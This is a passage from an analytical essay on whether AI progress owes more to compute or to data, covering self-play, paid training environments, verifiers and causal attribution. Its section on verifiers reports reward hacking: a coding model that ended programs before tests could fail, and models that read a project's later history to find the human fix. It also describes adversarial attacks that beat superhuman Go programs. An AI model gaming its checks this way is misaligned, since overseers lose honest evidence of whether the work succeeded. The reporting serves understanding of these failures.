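*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, the game Anthony and colleagues had used. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 and compared them with a program that plays these boards perfectly. In the range where players were still improving, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

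Jones then varied how much each network searched during play. A network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. This trade held over a wide range of playing strengths and was much steadier than the trades between compute and text. Hex has exact rules and a known best result, so training isn't limited by a shortage of facts or an unreliable check. However, the experiment measured a trade between two kinds of compute, and none of the networks used human games.

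Better algorithms can reduce the compute that self-play needs, even when the rules and the human data stay the same. David Wu's 2019 paper on the Go program KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported a 50-fold reduction in compute compared with similar systems. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while ELF had used thousands for two weeks. A rate measured with AlphaZero's method would have been badly out of date within two years.

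In reinforcement learning for agents, the rate depends on whether compute goes into more environments, more tasks or more rollouts per task. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the three separately. For a model with 8 billion parameters working on mathematics and code, doubling the number of environments cut the part of the error due to having too few of them by about 25 percent. Doubling the number of tasks cut the corresponding part by 16 percent, and doubling the number of rollouts cut it by 7 percent. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that they tested. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. Two runs that divided the same compute differently among environments, tasks and rollouts ended up 14 percentage points apart.

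Performance also began to collapse at different ratios of synthetic to real data: about 9 to 1 for environments, 3.4 to 1 for tasks and only 1.4 to 1 for rollouts. He et al. attribute the difference to how firmly something outside the model constrains each kind of data. A new environment brings its own rules and responses, whereas another rollout on a familiar task mostly repeats what the model already does. Rollouts are the easiest of the three to produce with compute alone, while useful new environments usually take more work to build.

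## What must people still supply?

In most systems, people still have to supply the environments, tasks and verifiers, and usually the text used to train the starting model. Compute can then generate a huge amount of training data from these inputs.

| System | Environment | Tasks | Verifier | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | The opening position | Rules of the game | Random weights |
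| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Matches | The game's own result | 971,000 recorded human games |
| AlphaProof | Lean | About a million human problems, translated by a model | Lean | A network that had imitated human proofs |
| R1-Zero | A way to run code | About 80,000 questions | Known answers and software tests | A model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Written by the model | Python | A pretrained coding model |

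AlphaZero needed the least from people, and the reasons have a lot to do with board games.

### Why board games were easy

Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* lists features of chess and Go that suit self-play. The simulator is the game itself, so practice is identical to real play, and running it takes little compute. Games are short, at about 40 moves in chess and 200 in Go, and a player chooses among roughly 35 moves per turn in chess or 250 in Go. Most games have a winner, so the results show which version of the program is better.

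The two sides also have directly opposed interests. In such a game, some strategy does as well as possible against the toughest opponent and at least as well against anyone weaker. A program that finds this strategy by playing itself doesn't need to know how people play. But it may not improve steadily along the way. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that always plays rock will lose to one that learns to play paper, which will lose to scissors, which will lose to rock, so each version beats the last without being better overall.

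StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight over a map, also has two opposed sides and a clear winner. But players see only part of the map, a game lasts thousands of steps, and each step offers about 10²⁶ possible actions. A program that acts at random will almost never find a sensible plan. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind therefore began training AlphaStar on human games (*Nature*, 2019). A network that only imitated those games already ranked above 84 percent of players. Further training against a league of other versions of itself took AlphaStar above 99.8 percent. Some members of the league were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players, which helped to break rock-paper-scissors cycles. A penalty for straying from human play also kept useful strategies from disappearing during training.

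AlphaStar started from human data, though in principle enough compute might have replaced it, since the game still had two opposed sides. Meta's Cicero (2022) had a more basic need for human data because it played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances in ordinary language and no one does well without cooperating.

Cooperation depends on shared conventions, and self-play may settle on ones that people don't use. If two programs learn to drive by practising only with each other, they may both choose the left side of the road. This works in training but would be dangerous in France, where people drive on the right. Educating Silicon notes that Cicero's developers reported this kind of problem. A self-play method that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned to play in ways that didn't fit their norms.

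Meta trained the language model in Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing AI, on messages from about 40,000 human games and penalised self-play that departed too far from human behaviour. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. More self-play wouldn't have removed the need for human data, because the rules of Diplomacy don't determine what other players expect.

### The market for environments and tasks

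AI companies now buy much of what their models practise on. For example, the environment may be a working copy of Excel, the task may be to make a table of revenue by region, and the verifier may compare the result with a reference spreadsheet. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for an Epoch AI newsletter. Most prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. According to SemiAnalysis, the labs have outsourced much of the work of copying websites because it takes a lot of routine engineering.

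The most reliable spending figures are for Mercor, which hires experts as contractors to write tasks and scoring guides. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent of that, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of foundation models. About two-thirds of revenue, or some $410 million, goes to the contractors. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) gives a figure of $2 billion for June, which is an annualised rate rather than a year's income.

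Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in before Mercor bought it in July. Foody, who runs Mercor, also announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion.

Estimates for the whole market are less precise. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, puts spending on outside data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, without a breakdown. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates about $9.3 billion for 2026, but that figure includes data for testing and deploying models as well as training them.

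Figures for Anthropic's spending on environments alone vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expects labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. I trust the lower figure more for 2025, because a budget under discussion is weak evidence of money spent. Either way, compute costs much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026. Even the full $1 billion would be about 6 percent of a year's compute and infrastructure expense at that rate.

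### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, expects labs to pay more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the compute that a single task uses up in training. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, valued at $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

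If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. Buying a shoddy $100 task would then be a false economy, so they predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Suppose half of all $100 tasks are useless, while $1,000 tasks always work. If the lab also spends $2,400 on compute for each task, a working task costs $5,000 in total with the $100 tasks and $3,400 with the $1,000 tasks. If it spends only $100 on compute for each task, the totals are $400 and $1,100. Which kind of task costs less therefore depends on how much compute each task uses and on whether the lab notices the bad tasks early. A few trial attempts would expose many of them for a small part of the $2,400.

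The compute figure may also be too high. A lab can run its own model for less than it charges customers, although Erdil and colleagues reply that it could have sold the same compute at full price. Xiaomi's 2026 training run used 16 attempts per task at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens each time a task came up, compared with 32 million in Mechanize's example. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, which came after the prediction, approach "a few thousand dollars" only at the upper end. Mechanize also has an obvious interest in tasks being expensive. Still, the core of the argument seems right for the largest labs, whose attempts are long and whose compute bills are much larger than what they pay for data.

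### Models that build environments

The obvious way to save money is to have models build the environments too. This works well when people have already written a good verifier. *SWE-smith*, a 2025 paper by John Yang and colleagues, starts from existing software projects whose tests all pass. Human programmers wrote the projects and most of the tests. A program or model then inserts a bug that makes some tests fail, and the task is to fix it. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. After training on around 5,000 successful solutions written by a stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

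Results are worse when a model has to imitate a whole product. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading labs, told Transformer that expertise is the bottleneck. Tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions need experts in attacking models, and the supply of such experts is limited. Experiments by He and colleagues give some grounds for optimism, since models tolerated a much higher ratio of synthetic to real environments than of synthetic to real rollouts.

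Experts can also write rules instead of examples. For a cancer centre in New York, specialists working with the data company Snorkel AI wrote eight rules for classifying patients' records, then refined them against 3,200 records experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified a type of breast cancer with 93 percent accuracy, according to 姚 (2026) in *大模型竞争进入下半场*.

Human and synthetic data are hard to separate in practice. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. The work passed through several subcontractors to students, who did it for 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The buyer usually checked only 3 to 5 percent of the items, so the contractors did those carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest.

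### How cheaply can an answer be checked?

Fields differ enormously in the cost of a verdict, and this probably explains much of the difference in what self-made data has achieved.

| Field | What checks an answer | Usual wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | The rules | Far less than a second | Nothing within the game |
| Formal mathematics | Lean | Seconds to minutes | Whether the statement means what people intended |
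| Programming | Software tests | Seconds to hours | Bugs without a test, poor design |
| Office work | Reference files or an AI grader | Minutes | Anything the grader overlooks |
| Essays and fiction | Readers or an AI judge | Minutes to days | Readers disagree |
| Biology | Laboratory and clinical experiments | Days to years | Effects in other conditions |
| Long projects | How the project turns out | Months to years | Which decision caused the result |

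Educating Silicon points out that mathematics is harder to learn from than Go, even though both have exact rules. A self-play game nearly always shows which player was better. But when the proof checker Lean rejects a whole proof, the rejection doesn't show how to fix it, and on a hard problem a model may have thousands of proofs rejected in a row.

Mathematics is nonetheless where AI went furthest in 2026. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) reports that by September AI could solve Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent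 of them.

About 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A formal check catches such errors in any proof it covers. This matters because human referees could not keep up with hundreds of papers arriving at once.

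The results don't show how much of the model's skill came from its own rollouts. People also supplied the list of problems, the proof checker and centuries of mathematical writing. A checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is important. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes an explosion of mathematical output and imagines how progress could stall even with superhuman AI, while stating that this is not a prediction.

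In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) describes having thought that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Partly because of progress in checkable fields, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI research has good verifiers for some of its work, such as measuring whether a program runs faster or a training method lowers prediction error. But a test at full scale can take weeks and cost millions, and some skills, such as choosing which experiments to run, have no quick test. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that the data for many such skills doesn't exist yet because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Patel (2026) still maintains in *Responding to objections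 to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. The forecast therefore depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like the rest of the economy, and the mathematics results can't show whether it is.

### Slow, costly and missing feedback

More chips don't shorten the wait for each attempt's result. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, which had to run one after another. If every attempt took a month, a developer could run any number of attempts in parallel but would finish only about 12 steps a year. Transformer gives the extreme example of an anti-ageing medicine, which might take 60 years to test. Self-driving cars have had a milder version of the problem, because safety limits how quickly developers can put each new version on the road to collect data. The technology has therefore taken decades, while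 AlphaZero took hours.

A simulator can shorten the wait if it is accurate enough. An accurate simulator is trivial to build for Go, but a simulated cell is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and a model that practises in it may learn to exploit its mistakes. Educating Silicon predicts that even a very good simulation of biology would reduce the number of failed clinical trials but not remove the need for trials.

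Robotics lacks both starting data and a quick way to check results. Language models could start with the web, but nobody has an equivalent archive of physical movement. Vedder calls robot learning "science rich and data poor" in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder expects reinforcement learning to work eventually through simulators built from real scenes, and considers this the field's main unsolved problem.

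Companies are collecting the missing data from people. 姚 reports that Mecka AI pays ordinary people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, and that investors valued the company at $500 million within two years of its founding. Such data already helps. Vedder writes that GPT-6 Astra, whose training included recordings from people's viewpoint and from remotely operated robots, can control a robot on basic tasks without further practice.

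### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If skill in one subject reliably carried over to others, the slow fields would matter much less, since a model could practise on mathematics and then do well at law. The evidence is mixed. Absolute Zero got better at mathematics by practising only on code, but those two subjects are closely related. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those with strong mathematics scores had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects fairly well, while training the model to imitate written solutions often made it worse at them.

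Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models on six kinds of checkable task. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different subject. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly had to train on the same kind of task to improve. The researchers think this is because pretraining had already covered the first three subjects well. If they are right, training in one field can bring out what a model learned from human text about another, but can't make up for text it never saw.

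Buyers seem to have reached a similar view. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but teach skills that transfer less well than those from other tasks, and demand is shifting towards office work. willdepue argues that models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if they had equally good data for them. That is a guess, but companies are copying hundreds of business applications for models to practise on, which suggests that practising on proofs doesn't teach models to use them.

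### Verifiers that reward wrong answers

Reinforcement learning makes whatever answers the verifier accepts more common, including wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 2 of 100 attempts, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1 in 50 of the failures. It then accepts two right answers and about two wrong ones, so about half the reward goes to errors. If the model solved an easier task half the time, about 98 percent of the answers the same verifier accepted would be right. Verifiers therefore have to get stricter as tasks get harder.

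Models also find unintended shortcuts, which is called reward hacking. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a coding model that learned to end a program before the tests could fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about reward hacking more than anything else. One mentioned models that look through a project's later history, which contains the human programmer's fix. Builders have to close such loopholes over many rounds.

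A verifier can also reject correct answers. Z Finance reports that some Chinese data companies publish tests with checks so narrow that a correct answer in an unexpected form gets zero, because low scores help them sell training data. A model trained on such checks would learn to avoid good solutions.

A model's test score can rise even with a bad verifier, so a rising score is poor evidence that the verifier works. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model for wrong answers, and its score on a standard test still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models gained little or nothing. The training had apparently brought out habits that Qwen already had, and later work suggested that the model had already seen some of the test problems.

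### Positions that self-play never visits

The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, but they can score only the games that a program actually plays. To find what KataGo had missed, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, they report that the adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

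Human amateurs easily beat the adversary. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, a mistake that a decent amateur would notice. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

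Self-play has trouble correcting this kind of error. Both players rate the ring as safe, so neither attacks it, and the position rarely comes up in training. Search relies on the same network's evaluations, and the result of a finished game could correct them only if the game included such an attack.

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: repeated training against new adversaries and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with further variations on the ring. People had used compute to find the weakness, once they changed the goal from playing well to beating one particular opponent. More compute and hand-picked positions then fixed particular weaknesses, but the programs did not learn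 the general rule that a ring of stones can die.

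## Is "compute or data?" a badly formed question?

The question "compute or data?" is badly formed if it asks for a single correct split of the credit, because the two work together and compute can now produce some of the data. Narrower questions do have answers, such as how much better a system would get with ten times the compute and the same human text. Much of the public argument is instead about whether engineers should build their own knowledge into AI systems, and the best-known advocates of compute and of data largely agree on that.

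### The case for compute

The most influential argument for compute is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. If the amount of computation were fixed, adding expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But within a few years researchers have far more computation, and programs built around expert knowledge are often bad at using it.

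Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern, as did Go about 20 years after chess. Sutton counts self-play, like search, as a way to use massive computation.

In this argument, Sutton contrasts compute with knowledge that researchers program in by hand, not with data. In the essay, he attributes modern speech recognition partly to "learning on huge training sets". In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a host suggested that Sutton wanted methods to scale with computation rather than data. Sutton changed "data" to "human input".

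*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues against relying on human data. Silver and Sutton write that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They expect systems to learn mainly from their own experience, which improves as the system does, while a fixed method for generating synthetic data would soon fall behind. David Silver, lead author of the AlphaGo papers, said in a talk reported by Physics World that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

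AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, so people supplied roughly one proof in a thousand. That ratio is a poor measure of how much the human data contributed, because AlphaProof also needed about a million problems written by people, and the early proofs may have mattered far more than their share of the total.

Silver and Sutton also argue that human scoring limits what a system can learn. If an expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They would rather base rewards on results, such as a student's exam marks or a material's measured strength. They don't want to remove people altogether, and they note in a footnote that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but much of that experience involves people.

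Language models are an awkward case for this side. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for such a system, since it gets some answers right, which reinforcement learning can then reward. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is fine in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into that approach.

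The evidence to date favours Patel on the starting point. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but only because pretraining on human text had made some of them correct. The systems that reached a high level from random weights did so in games. However, Sutton is predicting what will eventually win, so the success of language models so far can't refute him.

Sutton objects to some ways of turning compute into data. When Sequoia Capital interviewers asked him whether synthetic data was a general method that uses computation, he called it "a big mistake". He argued that a program that generates data describes a small, simplified world, but the real world is too complicated to simulate. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation.

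One interviewer replied that some self-driving companies had trained their systems mainly in simulators, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road. Javed would instead have the system build its own simulator from experience and correct it. This objection is strong against textbooks written to a developer's specification but weaker against self-play in Go, where the rules fully define the environment the program needs to learn.

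### The case for data

The classic argument for data is ten years older than Sutton's essay. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira wrote that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They recalled the excitement of having the Brown Corpus, which contained one million English words. In 2006 Google released word counts from a trillion words of web text. This text was full of spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences and had no part-of-speech labels, but being a million times larger made up for that.

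One of their examples is a photo-editing program by James Hays and Alexei Efros, which removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm worked well with millions.

Halevy and colleagues also explained that speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than some easier language tasks because large sets of examples already existed. People transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons. For a task such as labelling the grammar of sentences, someone had to pay skilled annotators to create the examples.

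They were arguing against hand-written grammars and elaborate rules, as was Sutton. Neither essay tests whether a given sum would be better spent on compute or data.

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* addresses a related question, whether algorithms or datasets limit AI progress, by comparing their ages at the time of six advances between 1994 and 2015. The main algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the main datasets less than three. For instance, the 2014 image-recognition network GoogLeNet used a type of algorithm proposed 25 years earlier and a set of labelled images, ImageNet, that had been available for four years. The essay infers that the availability of datasets may have limited progress.

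This is suggestive evidence about data and algorithms, but it leaves out compute. Each system ran on recent hardware, so a third column for the age of the hardware might make that look like the bottleneck instead. The list also includes only successes. To establish that new datasets bring breakthroughs, we would need to know how many new datasets produced no breakthrough.

Jack Morris brought the argument up to date in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris ties each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data:

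- deep neural networks made use of ImageNet;
- the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made use of the web;
- training on human preferences made use of people's ratings of text;
- reasoning models made use of verifiers, such as calculators and compilers.

The methods were mostly old, and Morris thinks others could have replaced them. If nobody had invented the transformer, some other network might have learned from the web. Morris cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival design until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. From this, Morris infers that a dataset limits how much any method can learn from it.

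The experiment shows only that a new design can matter less than its inventors hope. Two designs that reach the same level may both be well short of the limit, and Kim and colleagues later got much more out of a fixed collection of text by changing the training method and using more compute.

Verifiers, the fourth item in Morris's list, are the weakest evidence for the data side, because a compiler contains no examples. It gives feedback only when a model uses compute to write a program and a computer runs it. Silver and Sutton describe the same development, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, as learning from experience. The two sides disagree little about the facts, but one classifies verifiers as data and the other classifies a model's use of them as computation.

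The two sides also claim some of the same successes.

| Advance | Explanation from the compute side | Explanation from the data side |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | Massive, deep search, according to Sutton | A dataset of 700,000 grandmaster games, according to Edge |
| Speech recognition | Statistical methods that did much more computation, according to Sutton | Plentiful transcripts made for other purposes, according to Halevy and colleagues |
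| Reasoning models, 2024–25 | Learning from the model's own attempts, according to Silver and Sutton | A new data source, verifiers, according to Freethink |

Both columns can be right, since a system may need everything in its row.

### Causes that work together

A rectangle 4 metres wide and 9 metres long has an area of 36 square metres. It makes no sense to ask how many of those square metres come from the width. If either side were zero, the area would be zero.

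Asking about growth doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the rectangle grew from 2 by 3 metres to 4 by 9. If we widen it first, the extra width adds 6 square metres and the extra length then adds 24. If we lengthen it first, the length adds 12 and the width then adds 18. The total gain is 30 either way, but the amount due to width is 6 or 18 depending on the order.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article on genes and environment, the biologist Richard Lewontin explained when such a division is possible (Lewontin, 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each one's contribution by counting bricks. But if one man only mixes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit. It would be just as absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height came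 from his genes.

Some questions about which of two causes contributed more have an answer. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer this one with classical physics, because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add.

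Language models fall into either group, depending on which inputs we list. The scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues adds a term that depends on the model's size to one that depends on the amount of text. Suppose a developer starts with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, then increases both tenfold. With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, prediction error falls by about 0.40. The larger size accounts for 0.20 of that drop and the extra text for the other 0.20, regardless of which is increased first.

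But compute isn't the same as size. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so it depends on both the size of the model and the number of tokens. If we list the inputs as compute and text, the order matters again:

- **Compute first.** The developer spends 100 times as much compute on the original 20 billion tokens, using each token once. That pays for a model with 100 billion parameters, and the error falls by 0.29. Adding the extra text, with the compute held fixed, then removes another 0.11.
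- **Text first.** The developer gets 200 billion tokens but keeps the original compute budget. This brings almost no improvement, because the budget was already close to the best balance between size and text. The extra compute then removes nearly the whole 0.40.

Compute therefore gets 71 percent of the credit in one order and almost 100 percent in the other. When the inputs were size and text, text got half the credit. All these results come from the same two training runs and the same formula.

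When researchers can't divide a result among its causes, they often divide the differences between results instead. Lewontin warns that they are then answering a different question, because the share of variation that comes from a cause depends on how much that cause varies in the group being studied. For example, genes may explain all the differences in who gets a disease today, yet a change of diet could still eliminate it.

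Suppose 20 AI companies train models on nearly the same web text with very different amounts of compute. Differences in compute will explain almost all the differences in performance, because the text barely differs. The text is still essential, since removing it would ruin all 20 models.

### When one input makes another

The rectangle example applied to AI long before models made their own data. But compute can also produce training examples, which makes compute and data less independent than a rectangle's width and length. This is a separate reason "compute or data?" is hard to answer, and a newer one, at least for the largest systems. Samuel's checkers program, a small exception, made its own data in the 1950s.

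In Lewontin's wall, one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks. The analogy would fit self-play only if the man mixing the mortar also had a machine that made bricks. We could still ask what would happen if he stayed at home, but the answer would depend on whether the bricks the machine had already made were still there. Likewise, the effect of removing compute depends on whether we keep the data it has already generated.

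AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run has the same ambiguity. If someone had given DeepMind all the games and their search probabilities, training would have needed only the 0.2 percent of the compute that went into learning, and data would look decisive. If DeepMind had instead lost the games but kept its computers, it could have generated similar games in about another 40 days, so the data would look replaceable and compute would look decisive.

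Both comparisons are valid. The first holds the data fixed while compute changes, and the second lets compute replace the data. With human data in 2012, they rarely gave different answers, because a developer who lost the data couldn't use compute to recreate it.

How training data is counted also depends on who made it. The training examples that DeepSeek saved from its models' output count as a product of compute for DeepSeek, but another company that trained on them would count them simply as data.

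### Questions that still have answers

The philosopher Robert Northcott accepts most of Lewontin's criticism but thinks that the conclusion goes too far. In Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, the strength of a cause is the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative, while everything else stays the same:

strength = *E*(*C*₁ and *W*) − *E*(*C*₀ and *W*).

*E* is the size of the effect, *C*₁ is the actual level of the cause, *C*₀ is the alternative level, and *W* stands for the background conditions. Once someone has chosen *C*₀ and *W*, the strength is a definite number, even when the causes interact, but other choices give other numbers.

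Northcott uses an invented farm where plants grow to an average height of 50 units. Replacing some of the cheap fertiliser with an expensive one would add 7.5 units, and planting more of a better breed would add 2.5. If those are the farmer's options, fertiliser is the better purchase. But if the options are a smaller change in fertiliser that adds 3 units and a complete switch to the better breed that adds 5, the farmer should buy seeds. Knowing whether fertiliser or breed is more important in general doesn't help the farmer.

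AI companies face choices of this kind. *The Data Wall is Important*, a blog post on the limited supply of human text, argues that "on the margin, great datasets are king." Whether that is true depends on the company and the time. In the worked example on exchange rates, the smaller model gained more from added size, while the larger one gained more from generated text.

When compute can make data, the answer to "what would ten times more compute have added?" depends on whether the amount of data can grow too. If a player is trained on a fixed set of games, extra compute goes into a larger network or more passes over the same positions, which the network may start to memorise. A self-play system can also use extra compute to generate new games against a stronger opponent. Jones measured a gain of about 500 Elo points in Hex for ten times the training compute, but that result applies only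 when the supply of games can grow.

The answer also depends on whether there is a verifier. Two companies with plenty of compute may get very different results from it if only one can check its models' output.

### Dividing the credit anyway

Sometimes people want a single division of credit, for instance to decide who should be paid. The Shapley value is a standard way to produce one in game theory. *Cooperative Games*, a textbook chapter, introduces it with a party of adventurers who must share 1,000 gold coins after defeating a dragon. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the party, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

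Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the conditions behind the method. The shares must add up to the total, and a member who never makes a difference gets nothing. Members who play identical roles get equal shares. If the party plays two games, each member's share of the combined result is the sum of their shares from the two games. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula satisfies all four conditions.

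For compute and data, the formula is short. Let *v* be the score that a combination of inputs achieves, and let the score with neither be zero. Then

compute's share = ½ · *v*(compute alone) + ½ · [*v*(both) − *v*(data alone)],

and data gets the rest. "Alone" needs a definition, because data with no compute at all would achieve nothing. Here "data alone" means the human data with a small, fixed compute budget, and "compute alone" means a large budget with no human data. All the scores below are invented.

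| Situation | Compute alone | Human data alone | Both | Compute's credit | Data's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute can't make data | 0 | 10 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Compute can make data | 100 | 10 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Compute can make data, and the human data is much better | 100 | 70 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

In the first row, compute adds nothing if it comes first and 90 points if it comes second, for an average of 45. Data adds 10 points if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, for an average of 55.

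Only the score for compute alone changes between the first and second rows, because someone has found a way to do without the human data. The finished system scores 100 in both rows and may be the same system. For example, in early 2016 nobody had built a program as strong as the original AlphaGo without human games, but by late 2017 AlphaGo Zero had shown that it was possible. AlphaGo itself had not changed, so how much it owed to human games depends on whether we compare it with the alternatives known in 2016 or in 2017.

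In the third row, human data gets 35 points of credit even though adding it to a large compute budget improves nothing. All 35 points come from the orders in which data is added first. A developer who already had the compute would waste money by buying that data. Shapley values are a defensible way to split a reward, but someone deciding what to buy still needs to know how much each purchase would add to what they already have.

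Compute usually needs a verifier too. Suppose that, with no human data, compute and a verifier each score 0 alone, but they score 100 together. The formula then credits each with 50. The verifier might be a few pages of rules and the compute might cost millions of dollars, but the formula doesn't include cost.

Courts face a version of this problem when several people cause an injury and each has to pay part of the damages. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons* (*Fordham Law Review*), points out that "A was a more important cause of C than was B" has several meanings. A court has to pick one before it can divide the damages, and anyone dividing the credit for an AI system between compute and data has to do the same.

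### Capital that is itself produced

Economists have long had to deal with an input that is also an output. Growth accounting divides a country's growth among labour, capital such as machines and buildings, and a remainder that economists usually attribute to better technology. But factories make the machines, and better technology makes them easier to produce.

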